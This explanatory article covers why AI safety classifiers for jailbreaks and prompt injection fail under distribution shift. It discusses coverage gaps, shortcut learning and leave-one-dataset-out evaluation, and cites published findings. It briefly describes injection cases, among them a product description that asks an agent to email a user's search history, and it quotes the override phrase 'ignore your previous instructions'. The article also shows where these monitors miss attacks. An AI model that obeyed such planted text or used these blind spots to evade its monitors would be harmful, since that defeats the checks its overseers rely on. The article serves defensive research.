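# Distribution shift and training-data coverage in AI safety classifiers

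## What is a safety classifier, and what does it mean for training data to cover its inputs?

A safety classifier is a model that labels the input or output of an AI system as harmful or harmless. Developers run one alongside a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots and software agents) because a language model trained to refuse bad requests still complies with some of them. When the classifier flags text, the surrounding software may refuse the request, delete the text, stop the task or hand the case to a person.

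Many safety classifiers detect either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as role-play. A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions its user or operator never gave. It is called indirect when the text is embedded in an email, web page or other data that the model processes. Other classifiers detect requests for dangerous knowledge, such as help with a cyberattack, or signs that the model itself is misbehaving.

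### Where the classifier sits

The simplest place for a safety classifier is in front of the model. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a gateway of this kind, in which the classifier receives a single string, with no memory of earlier requests, and the software either blocks the string or forwards it unchanged. The same classifier or a second one can check the model's reply before the user gets it.

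Agents also need a check on tool responses. An agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a calendar search or a payment function, and each tool's response goes into the text that the model works from. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents resistant to injection, describes a typical set-up with Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta. The software runs the classifier on every new tool response. If the safety score falls below 0.5, the software replaces the entire response with a notice that data has been omitted, so a false alarm removes everything the tool returned.

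Suppose a company trains a classifier on questions that people typed into a chatbot, labelled harmless, and on attack templates such as "ignore your previous instructions", labelled harmful. It then installs the classifier in an agent, where the inputs are JSON, a format in which programs exchange data as named fields. One input is a record with a single field reporting that a password has been updated, and nothing in the training set looked like it. A similar case has been tested. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran PIGuard, a published detector, on a confirmation of this kind, and it returned an injection score of 1.00, the maximum.

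### The kinds of classifier

The company could have built its classifier in several ways. The cheapest text-only option is a fine-tuned text classifier. Developers take a small pretrained model, often from the DeBERTa family, and adjust its weights on labelled examples until it outputs a usable probability of harm. Most of the fifteen detectors that Liu compared have between 68 million and 600 million parameters.

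Guard models are usually larger. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern of using a fine-tuned language model as the classifier. The model reads a list of hazard categories and a prompt, optionally with the response, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories violated. Current guard models have 1 to 9 billion parameters and need a graphics processor to run at a useful speed.

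An activation probe does not process the text itself. It works on the activations, the vectors of numbers that the monitored model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) on its way to an answer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest form. Take the activation vector x_j of each of the n tokens at one middle layer, multiply it by a learned weight vector w, and average:

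f = (1/n) · Σ_j w·x_j

The monitored model computes those vectors anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the running cost. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. However, whoever runs the probe needs access to the monitored model's internals.

The remaining option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to classify the input, which requires no training. The results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tried four prompts with the same model, and the share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, while the share of harmless inputs it flagged rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. Fomin treats each prompt as a fixed setting that can't be tuned. This limitation seems to come from how the answer is read, since Liu got an adjustable score from similar prompted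 models by comparing the probabilities they assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the reply.

Developers also use these classifiers in sequence. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of inputs, to a language model. The pair made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

### From labelled examples to a decision

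Training turns examples into a score. Each training example i has a label ℓ_i, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and the classifier computes a score s_i between 0 and 1 for it. A probe gets there by adding a constant to f and squashing the result with the logistic function. The training procedure then searches for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss:

−Σ_i [ ℓ_i · log s_i + (1 − ℓ_i) · log(1 − s_i) ]

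A confident wrong score makes this sum very large, so training pushes the scores of harmful examples towards 1 and those of harmless ones towards 0. The sum includes only the training examples. In the company's case, none of these are JSON, so a JSON record's score is a by-product of fitting chat questions and attack templates.

The software flags an input if its score s is above a threshold τ. Developers normally choose τ using labelled validation data that they keep out of training. Shire and Kim did this for five copies of one DeBERTa classifier that differed only in the random seed used in training. For each copy, they tried thresholds in steps of 0.002 and kept the one with the best F1, a summary measure defined below. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, with almost the same F1 each time. When nearly all validation examples score close to 0 or 1, nearly any threshold separates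 the two groups, so the validation set provides little basis for choosing τ.

Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. They gave missed attacks a weight of 5, false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2, and false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50. The weights differ so much because attacks are rare.

### The measures, and why rare attacks change them

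Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

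Recall and FPR each concern one class, so they stay put when the proportion of attacks changes. Precision does not. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a paper on detecting phishing websites, gives the relation, with r for the share of inputs that are attacks:

precision = R·r / (R·r + FPR·(1 − r))

Suppose a classifier has 98% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On a test set that is half attacks, its precision is 99% and its F1 is 0.985. If the same classifier runs on a million real inputs, of which one in a thousand is an attack, it catches 980 of the 1,000 attacks but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless inputs. Only 980 of the 10,970 alarms are correct, so precision drops to about 9% and F1 to 0.16.

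Catching every attack would raise the classifier's precision only from 8.9% to 9.1%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% would raise precision to about 50%, while an FPR of 2% would lower it to under 5%. A change of one percentage point in the FPR, too small to notice on most balanced tests, therefore determines whether reviewing the alarms is practical. Shire and Kim calculated precision for two classifiers they had trained, both with an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data. At 999 harmless inputs per attack, precision was 7.0% for one and 3.8% for the other.

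When a classifier monitors an agent, false alarms also accumulate within a task. If a task involves twenty tool outputs and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its tool outputs. On harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated office and banking environment, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of outputs and so would have blocked 69% of tasks.

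AUC can hide all this because it averages over every possible threshold, including those nobody would use. If 2% of harmless inputs score above every attack and the other 98% score below every attack, the AUC is 0.98. Yet any threshold low enough to catch even one attack has an FPR of at least 2%, and at one attack per thousand inputs, precision is always below 5%. For this reason, Liu and others report recall at a fixed low FPR, usually 1%.

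### Forms of distribution shift

All these figures describe performance on the data used to measure them. Anyone who deploys the classifier assumes that future inputs will resemble that data. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) points out that this assumption fails silently. Accuracy can fall from 95% to 80% without any error message, because correct labels for live traffic arrive late or never.

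A classifier's training data consist of inputs x and labels y drawn from a joint distribution p(x, y). The inputs it receives in use, and their labels, come from another distribution, q(x, y). Distribution shift is any difference between p and q. A joint distribution can be factored as p(x)·p(y|x) or as p(y)·p(x|y), and the usual taxonomy classifies shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. The classifier receives new kinds of inputs, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. The company's move from chat to JSON is mostly covariate shift, since the password record was harmless even before the classifier received any such records. *Shift Happens* (2021) states that covariate shift can still hurt any classifier that is not Bayes-optimal, meaning one that falls short of the best possible rule. A real classifier approximates p(y|x)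 where it had training data and extrapolates elsewhere.

Label shift is a change in p(y), the share of attacks, while attacks and harmless inputs each look as they did before. It is nearly universal in this field because training sets tend to be balanced. Attacks make up 53% of Shire and Kim's training set and 47% of Fomin's collection. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose a classifier trained on an even split gives an input a score of 0.9, and that score is accurate for such a split. The odds that the input is an attack are then 9 to 1. If only one input in a thousand is an attack, the odds shrink by a factor of 999, to 9 in 999, and the probability falls to about 0.9%. Anyone who knows the new share of attacks can easily correct for label shift by rescaling the scores or moving the threshold.

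Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so the same text now deserves a different label. The obvious cause is a new policy. If an operator that used to allow requests for working exploit code decides to forbid them, the "harmless" labels on past requests become wrong, and training on more data with the old labels makes the classifier worse. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest form of shift, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels. Guard models have some advantage because an operator can rewrite the list of hazards in the prompt, whereas a probe or a small text classifier needs relabelled data and retraining.

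A change in where text appears can also cause concept shift. In one attack from Fomin's collection, a shop's tool returns a laptop's product description containing a polite request to fetch the user's search history and email it to somebody. The request would be ordinary if the user had typed it, but in a tool response it is an injection. A classifier that receives the text without its source has to give both the same score. The move from chat to tools would be only covariate shift if the input included the source, but without it the correct label for the same text changes. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) treats the general problem that covariate shift may no longer hold once information about the input is lost.

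### Coverage

Real traffic is a mixture of input types, and much of what goes wrong comes from types that the training mixture left out. Coverage is the extent to which a training set contains, with each label, the kinds of input that occur in use. The phrase "with each label" matters, because a type of input can be well covered on one side and missing on the other. For the company's classifier the position is this:

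| | Chat messages | JSON from a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Covered, by chat questions | Missing: confirmations, records, lists |
| Harmful | Covered, by attack templates | Missing: instructions planted inside a field |

Training needs harmless JSON to keep the FPR low on tool responses, and attacks inside JSON to keep recall high. Filling only one gap is also risky. If the company added poisoned JSON but no clean JSON, the format alone would predict the label in its training set, and the classifier could learn to rely on it. A feature like this, which works in training but not in general, is called a shortcut.

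A classifier's overall FPR is an average of its FPRs on different types of harmless input, weighted by how common each type is. Because those rates differ, the overall FPR means little without a description of the harmless inputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages in Liu's tests and 66.9% of the harmless JSON outputs of τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service agents. If a tenth of the harmless traffic were such JSON and the rest web pages, the overall rate would be about 7%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that the precision of a detector that examines whole records of an agent's run also depended on the type of harmless input. With the threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks making up 2% of cases, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard negatives, which are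 harmless runs that resemble attacks.

A classifier can succeed or fail on inputs its training data doesn't cover. The documentation of Prompt Guard 2 mentions no training on tool outputs, yet in Liu's tests its smaller version flagged none of the harmless ones and caught 61% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% FPR. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) ran the same version on 133 injected tool responses, and it caught none. They work for a company that was comparing its own guard with Prompt Guard 2, and they used the default threshold, whereas Liu used a tuned one. AgentDojo's attacks are also blunt orders to the model, much like the templates that circulate in chat, while Dingeto and Leeney's look like routine business notes, such as a changed address for sending account summaries. "Attacks inside tool responses" was too broad a category to predict either result.

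The type also has to describe the whole input, including the text around an attack. PIGuard's training set included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, the detector caught 52% of the attacks it had trained on and 56% of the others, so training on an attack's wording did not help the detector catch it there.

No training set covers every input a classifier might receive, partly because of cost. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, with harmful and harmless examples of each. They left out very long prompts, both harmful and harmless, because including them made training 22 times as expensive, and they tried to make up for the gap with a better probe design.

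## Why can a classifier score well in testing and still learn the wrong rule?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its average loss on the training examples. Two rules that give those examples the same scores have the same loss, so the loss can't distinguish between them, even if developers intended only one. The company in the earlier example wants to flag attempts to manipulate a model, but the cruder rule of flagging anything that looks like a template fits its chat questions and attack templates just as well.

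If developers make a test set by splitting the same data at random, it contains the same two kinds of text in the same proportions, so it won't expose the cruder rule. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training examples and on new ones from the same source but fails on data from elsewhere, unlike an overfitted rule, which works only on the training examples. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. It classified new images of this kind easily, but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all fitted the training data, and nothing in it indicated that shape was the intended feature.

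Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that performed well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. AI safety classifiers can learn to recognise datasets in a similar way. Fomin found features inside prompt-attack probes that mainly identify the dataset a text came from. According to Geirhos and colleagues, collecting more data from the same sources rarely helps, because the new data contains the same misleading pattern.

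### A worked example with two features

Suppose half of the company's training examples are attacks, all in template format, and half are harmless, all in chat format. Suppose also that the classifier can compute a signal of malicious intent that fires on 90% of attacks and 10% of harmless texts, whatever their format. A rule that flags the template format classifies every example correctly, while a rule that flags the intent signal is right on 90%. A developer who compared the two rules on held-out data would pick the format rule.

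Now suppose a share q of the harmless examples also use the template format. The format rule wrongly flags all of them. Harmless examples are half the data, so the rule's accuracy is 1 − q/2, which is 99% when q is 2%. A classifier can therefore score 99% on held-out data while ignoring intent and flagging every harmless template it receives.

A third rule, "flag if both", requires the template format and the intent signal together. It catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless templates, so its accuracy is

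0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1q) = 0.95 − 0.05q

This exceeds 1 − q/2 once q is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. The difference comes from templated texts that don't trigger the intent signal. Attacks of this kind make up 5% of the data, and harmless texts of this kind make up 45% × q. Flagging all of them gives the fewest errors only while most are attacks, which is when q is below 1/9. A flexible classifier trained with cross-entropy switches at the same value of q, because the score that minimises its loss on these texts is the share of them that are attacks, 1/(1 + 9q), which falls below 0.5 once q passes 1/9.

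"Flag if both" still misses every attack in chat format. All the chat messages in the training set are harmless, including those on which the intent signal fires. Adding harmless templates can't change that, so the company needs to add attacks in chat format. If q stays at 0.5 and a share a of the attacks are chat messages, the accuracy of "flag if both" is 0.925 − 0.45a, while the intent rule stays at 0.9. The intent rule is therefore more accurate only when a is above 1/18, or about 5.6%. In general, a must be above (1 − q)/9, which is about 8.9% when q = 0.2.

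If the company adds chat attacks but no harmless templates, the best rule becomes "flag if either", which flags any input with the template format or the intent signal. This rule catches nearly every attack but also flags every harmless template. The table gives the accuracy of all four rules.

| Rule | Original data | Half of harmless texts are templates | Half of attacks are chat messages | Both changes |
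|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the format | **100%** | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Flag if both | 95% | **92.5%** | 72.5% | 70% |
| Flag if either | 95% | 72.5% | **92.5%** | 70% |
| Flag the intent | 90% | 90% | 90% | **90%** |

Harmless examples and harmful ones therefore repair different errors, and a large supply of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other.

The best score in each column also falls as the training data improve, from 100% to 92.5% to 90%. A test set split from better data is harder because the classifier can no longer infer the answer from the format. A team that judges changes to its training data by held-out accuracy would reject both improvements.

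### The same pattern in language data

The best-known evidence from text comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI, the standard dataset, answered "yes" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. MNLI has 2,158 training examples that support this shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Even the 261 are weak evidence against the shortcut, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model can get those right by learning a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first.

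McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, in which the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer half the time. All four models they tested had done well on MNLI's own test set. On the HANS examples where the shortcut fails, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing would have given 50%. BERT, the strongest of them, scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Other work had found that BERT handles subjects and objects well in grammatical tasks, so it probably had the information it needed, but training on MNLI did little to make it use that information.

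McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-style examples, about 8% of the size of MNLI, and retrained the models. The models now did very well on HANS, except that one of them ignores word order and so could not solve some cases. BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. To check whether the models had only memorised the sentence patterns, the team withheld some patterns from the added data and tested on those. BERT handled several of them, but it scored 0% on passive sentences for which the right answer was "yes", likely because the added data still included many passives for which the answer was "no". The one-sided additions had produced a new shortcut, much as chat attacks without harmless templates do in the worked example.

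### Reweighting the training data

The company might already have a few harmless templates, too few to change the outcome. Instead of collecting more, it could make each one count for more. Write p_train(x, y) for the distribution of the training data and p_use(x, y) for the distribution of inputs and labels in use. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by

w(x, y) = p_use(x, y) / p_train(x, y)

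When the training procedure averages the weighted loss over the training distribution, p_train cancels, and what remains is the average loss in use:

Σ p_train · (p_use / p_train) · loss = Σ p_use · loss

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed covariate shift, where the weight depends only on the input x. If the model is too simple to express the true relation between inputs and labels, the best weight, given enough data, is the ratio of x's density in use to its density in training. Such a model must make errors somewhere, and these weights move them to inputs that are rare in use. If the model can express the true relation, equal weights are best.

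Weighting can also make training depend heavily on a few examples. Suppose templates make up 10 of 10,000 harmless training examples but half of the harmless inputs the classifier receives in use. Matching that proportion gives each template a weight of 500 and every other harmless example a weight of about 0.5, so ten texts account for half of the total harmless weight. If one of the ten were mislabeled, 5% of the total would rest on a wrong label.

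If the training data contain no harmless templates, the method has no examples to weight. It requires p_train to be above zero wherever p_use is, which is called the support condition. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the weighted loss equals the true average loss when this condition holds. When it fails, the weighted loss is always too low because it leaves out the loss on inputs that the training data don't cover, so the company would be minimising an underestimate.

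Fang and colleagues give a small example in which a classifier's accuracy outside the region covered by its training data depends on luck. Points lie in four squares arranged two by two, and the training data come only from the left-hand squares, red at the top and blue at the bottom. A classifier learns a horizontal boundary, which extends into the right-hand squares. If those squares have the same colours as the left-hand ones, it classifies them correctly. If their colours are reversed, accuracy over all four squares is 50%. The training data are the same in both cases, so reweighting the training examples can't help.

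They recommend collecting some labelled examples from the uncovered region and adding them directly to the training set. To find that region, they use a model that estimates whether an input resembles the training inputs, without considering its label. They say it is "very rare" for only the combination of input and label to be new, but safety classifiers may be an exception. The company's training set has plenty of templates but none labelled harmless, and a check on inputs alone could easily miss this gap.

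### A bound on error in a new domain

Learning theory offers a more general statement about how much a classifier can lose. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a source domain S, which supplies the labelled training data, and a target domain T, where the classifier will run. For every rule h in a class H of rules that the classifier could learn,

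ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h in the two domains. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the domains differ in ways that matter to rules in H. Two rules in H may disagree more often on inputs from one domain than on inputs from the other, and d(S, T) is twice the largest such gap over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, equals ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), where h* is the rule in H with the lowest combined error in the two domains.

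The bound follows from three inequalities. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. That rate differs from their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most ½·d(S, T). Their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

The worked example shows how loose this bound can be. The source is the company's original data, and the target is the last column of the table, where format is unrelated to the label. H contains the four rules. The intent rule has the lowest combined error, 0.1 in each domain, so λ is 0.2. The format and intent rules disagree on 10% of source inputs and 50% of target inputs. No other pair of rules has a larger gap between the two rates, so half the divergence is 0.4. For the format rule, the bound is 0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and its true target error is 0.5. For the intent rule, the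 bound is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7, although its true target error is only 0.1.

The bound holds for both rules but is lower for the worse one. This will always happen when a shortcut has the lowest source error, because the divergence and λ are the same for every rule in H. The bound gives a reason to distrust source error as a guide to target error, but it can't be used to pick the better rule.

The bound is also only an upper limit, so it doesn't promise any particular level of performance. Ben-David and colleagues stress that it depends on λ, which nobody can measure without labelled data from the target. They give the example of a spam filter trained on one group of users and then given to another person, where λ is small if people generally agree on what spam is. If λ is large, no rule in H does well in both domains, so training on source data alone can't be expected to produce a good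 rule for the target. An operator can cause this by changing the policy on exploit code, even if the inputs stay the same.

The divergence is easier to estimate because it requires no attack labels. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to separate source inputs from target inputs, and the better it does, the further apart the domains are. This classifier must be able to combine features. In the worked example, half of the texts are templates in both domains, and the intent signal fires on half of the texts in both. Only the combinations change, so monitoring each feature separately would not reveal the shift.

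Estimating the divergence from m unlabelled texts per domain adds a further term to the bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

4·√((2D·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

D is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the class is. For a linear probe on 4,096 activation values, D is 4,097. Even with a million texts from each domain, this term is about 1.4, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. The bound helps show which quantities matter, but it is much less useful for estimating a real classifier's losses.

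### When larger or pretrained models avoid shortcuts

The worked example assumes that training finds the rule with the fewest errors, but training also tends to find rules that are easy to learn. With a logistic output, the cross-entropy gradient for the weight on feature j is the sum over examples of (s_i − ℓ_i)·x_ij, where x_ij is the feature's value. Once a shortcut has brought the scores s_i close to the labels ℓ_i, every term is near zero and the weight on intent barely changes. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a version of this for a task in which the true label depends on a combination of inputs. The network first learns the simple spurious feature, which competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it. In experiments with an image network, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that shortcuts more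 strongly correlated with the label are easier to learn.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will leave a shortcut behind. They treat learning as compression, so the total cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the extra bits needed to encode the labels when its predictions are imperfect. The description is a one-off cost, while the extra bits grow with the number of training examples N. A more complex robust rule becomes cheaper than a shortcut when

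N > (extra bits to describe the robust rule) / (bits it saves per example)

If the intent rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the format rule and saves 0.1 bits per example, the classifier switches to it at 10,000 examples. If counterexamples are rarer and the intent rule saves only 0.01 bits per example, the switch happens at 100,000. In the company's original data, the format rule makes no errors, so the intent rule saves nothing and the classifier never switches, however much of that data it is trained on.

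Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. They also found an upper limit, since with very large training sets the networks memorised watermarks specific to one part of the data and relied less on the shape of the digit. Quirks that identify a source dataset could have the same effect on a safety classifier, though the researchers did not test text.

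The size of the network also affects whether it learns the true rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to predict whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The models could use the parity of the largest number as a shortcut, because it matched the answer in a chosen share of training examples. When it matched in 90%, two-layer models with two attention heads learned the true rule in 77% of runs, and one-layer models in at most 3%. The larger models apparently benefited from the gradient effect described above. Once the models had learned the shortcut, the remaining 10% of examples produced far larger gradients than the rest, and a model with enough capacity could learn the true rule from them.

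When the shortcut matched the label in only 50% of examples, making it useless, the same two-layer models never learned the rule. Chou and Hoang conclude that balancing the data can backfire. That may not apply to safety classifiers, because an imperfect sign of malicious intent is useful by itself, whereas knowing four of the five numbers doesn't help predict whether their sum is odd or even. It is safer to conclude only that a larger model still depends on the counterexamples.

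Pretraining has a similar limit. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained several models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. BERT without pretraining scored 49.9%, ordinary BERT 62.5%, and the larger RoBERTa, which was pretrained on ten times as much text, 77.1%. When they removed the training examples that contradicted the word-overlap shortcut, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a similar drop. Pretraining barely helped on a harder test of whether reordered sentences mean the same thing, and Tu and colleagues suggest that such difficult patterns need more counterexamples. Accuracy on ordinary validation data levelled off after about three passes through the training set, but accuracy on the challenging examples kept rising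 until about the tenth, so a developer who stopped training when validation accuracy levelled off would stop too early.

Results from image models look less consistent. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) reports that more pretraining data made models more robust. With less pretraining data, larger transformers had better average accuracy but still made many errors on the groups where the shortcut fails. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps with new kinds of input and does not correct a bias in the training data. They prove this for logistic regression. If the training inputs vary only along certain directions, gradient descent ends at the weights

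ŵ = w* + (the part of the initial weights at right angles to those directions)

The training data alone determine w*. Pretraining changes the initial weights, so it affects the classifier only along directions in which the training inputs never varied. For the company, those directions could include features peculiar to JSON, but not the difference between chat and template format, which varies throughout the training set. Strictly, the theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum, which it doesn't when a single feature separates the two classes perfectly.

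Experiments on image classifiers fit this account. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how much more accurate pretrained models were on shifted data than one would expect from their accuracy on unshifted data. Among 55 pretrained models, the largest gain was 1.80 percentage points on new photographs much like the training images, while some models gained substantially on sketches. This is compatible with the results on HANS, where pretraining helped models learn better from counterexamples already in the data.

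If pretraining handles some unfamiliar inputs, the fine-tuning dataset can be small, provided it doesn't contain the shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who knew in advance which bias to remove, fine-tuned a pretrained model to classify hair colour using 64 carefully balanced examples. This model was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, a large and biased collection of faces.

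## How much accuracy is lost on data from an unseen source?

A classifier can pass a test on randomly split data by learning a shortcut. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) exposes such shortcuts when they depend on recognising a familiar dataset. With K datasets, the tester trains K classifiers, each on all the datasets but one, and tests each on the dataset left out. Fomin applied this procedure, already used for other machine-learning tasks, to classifiers for malicious prompts and measured how much ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, had overestimated their performance.

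### Cross-validation against LODO

Fomin compiled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. They contain plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and harmless prompts and emails. One dataset had only 114 prompts, so Fomin merged it into a near-identical one, which left 17 datasets to hold out. The main classifier was a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's last layer, at the final token of the user's message.

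The probe's AUC fell from 0.996 under cross-validation to 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, so the chance that a random harmless prompt outscores a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Probes on three other models also had AUCs above 0.99 under cross-validation, but under LODO they lost 8.0 points (Gemma-3-27B), 15.4 points (Qwen-3.5-4B) and 16.5 points (Qwen-3.5-2B). A probe on a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, still reached only 0.910 under LODO.

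Six of the datasets come with an official test split. For these, Fomin could compare accuracy on new text from a familiar source with accuracy when the whole source was unfamiliar:

| Dataset | Contents | Source in training | Source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Password extraction, all harmful | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Mixed, 50% attacks | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Mixed, 40% attacks | 95.8% | 77.8% |
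| Enron | Business emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Mixed, 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Mixed, 37% attacks | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples, so the small gaps in the last two rows mean little. The Enron row matters most for anyone who has to review alarms. The probe flagged 0.8% of harmless emails when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it hadn't.

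Results also varied widely within one kind of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both collect harmful requests, yet the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a set of injections planted in tool responses, the same probe caught 98.9%, the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none, and the Llama-3.3-70B probe caught 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on the layer. A developer who changes the underlying model therefore can't assume that the old LODO results still apply.

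AUC understates the practical loss because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. With the threshold set to flag 0.4% of examples in the harmless datasets, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 20.5% of indirect injections and 11.5% of extraction attempts under LODO. At a false positive rate of 3%, it caught 60.4% and 54.1%.

The pooled AUC of 0.912 may understate how well each probe ranks its inputs, because it combines scores from 17 separately trained probes that don't share a scale into one ranking. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But differences in scale can't explain all of the loss, because AUC within a single held-out dataset fell as low as 0.655, on BIPIA, a set of injections placed in emails, tables and code.

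### Did the probes learn to recognise datasets?

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one label. Based on Fomin's counts, always guessing the more common label in a prompt's dataset would be right about 90% of the time. Recognising datasets would therefore help a classifier greatly under cross-validation but not at all under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, where the test dataset is absent from the training data.

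To test whether the activations contain information about which dataset an input came from, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features. This SAE had 131,072 features, of which only about 47 are active for a given token. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. A logistic regression trained to identify the dataset from these features was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 89.1% from the raw activations and 5.6% by chance.

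A probe could therefore use dataset identity, but this doesn't show that it does. Fomin's next step was to check which of the safety probe's weights depend on a particular dataset. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on everything, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. If the weight stays near 1.8 whichever dataset is left out, retention is about 0.9. If the weight drops to 0.06 when one particular dataset is left out, retention is 0.03, even if removing any other dataset barely changes the weight. Fomin found a feature like this, whose retention fell to 0.03 when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

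Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama share ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts fired at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts, so a developer who only checked how well each feature separates the two classes would have kept them.

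A feature can also have low retention because the other datasets contain few examples of what it detects. Six of the shortcut features depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction attempts. A feature that genuinely detects such attempts would lose its weight when Mosscap is missing from the training data. Retention alone can't be used to tell such a feature from one that relies on a quirk of the dataset.

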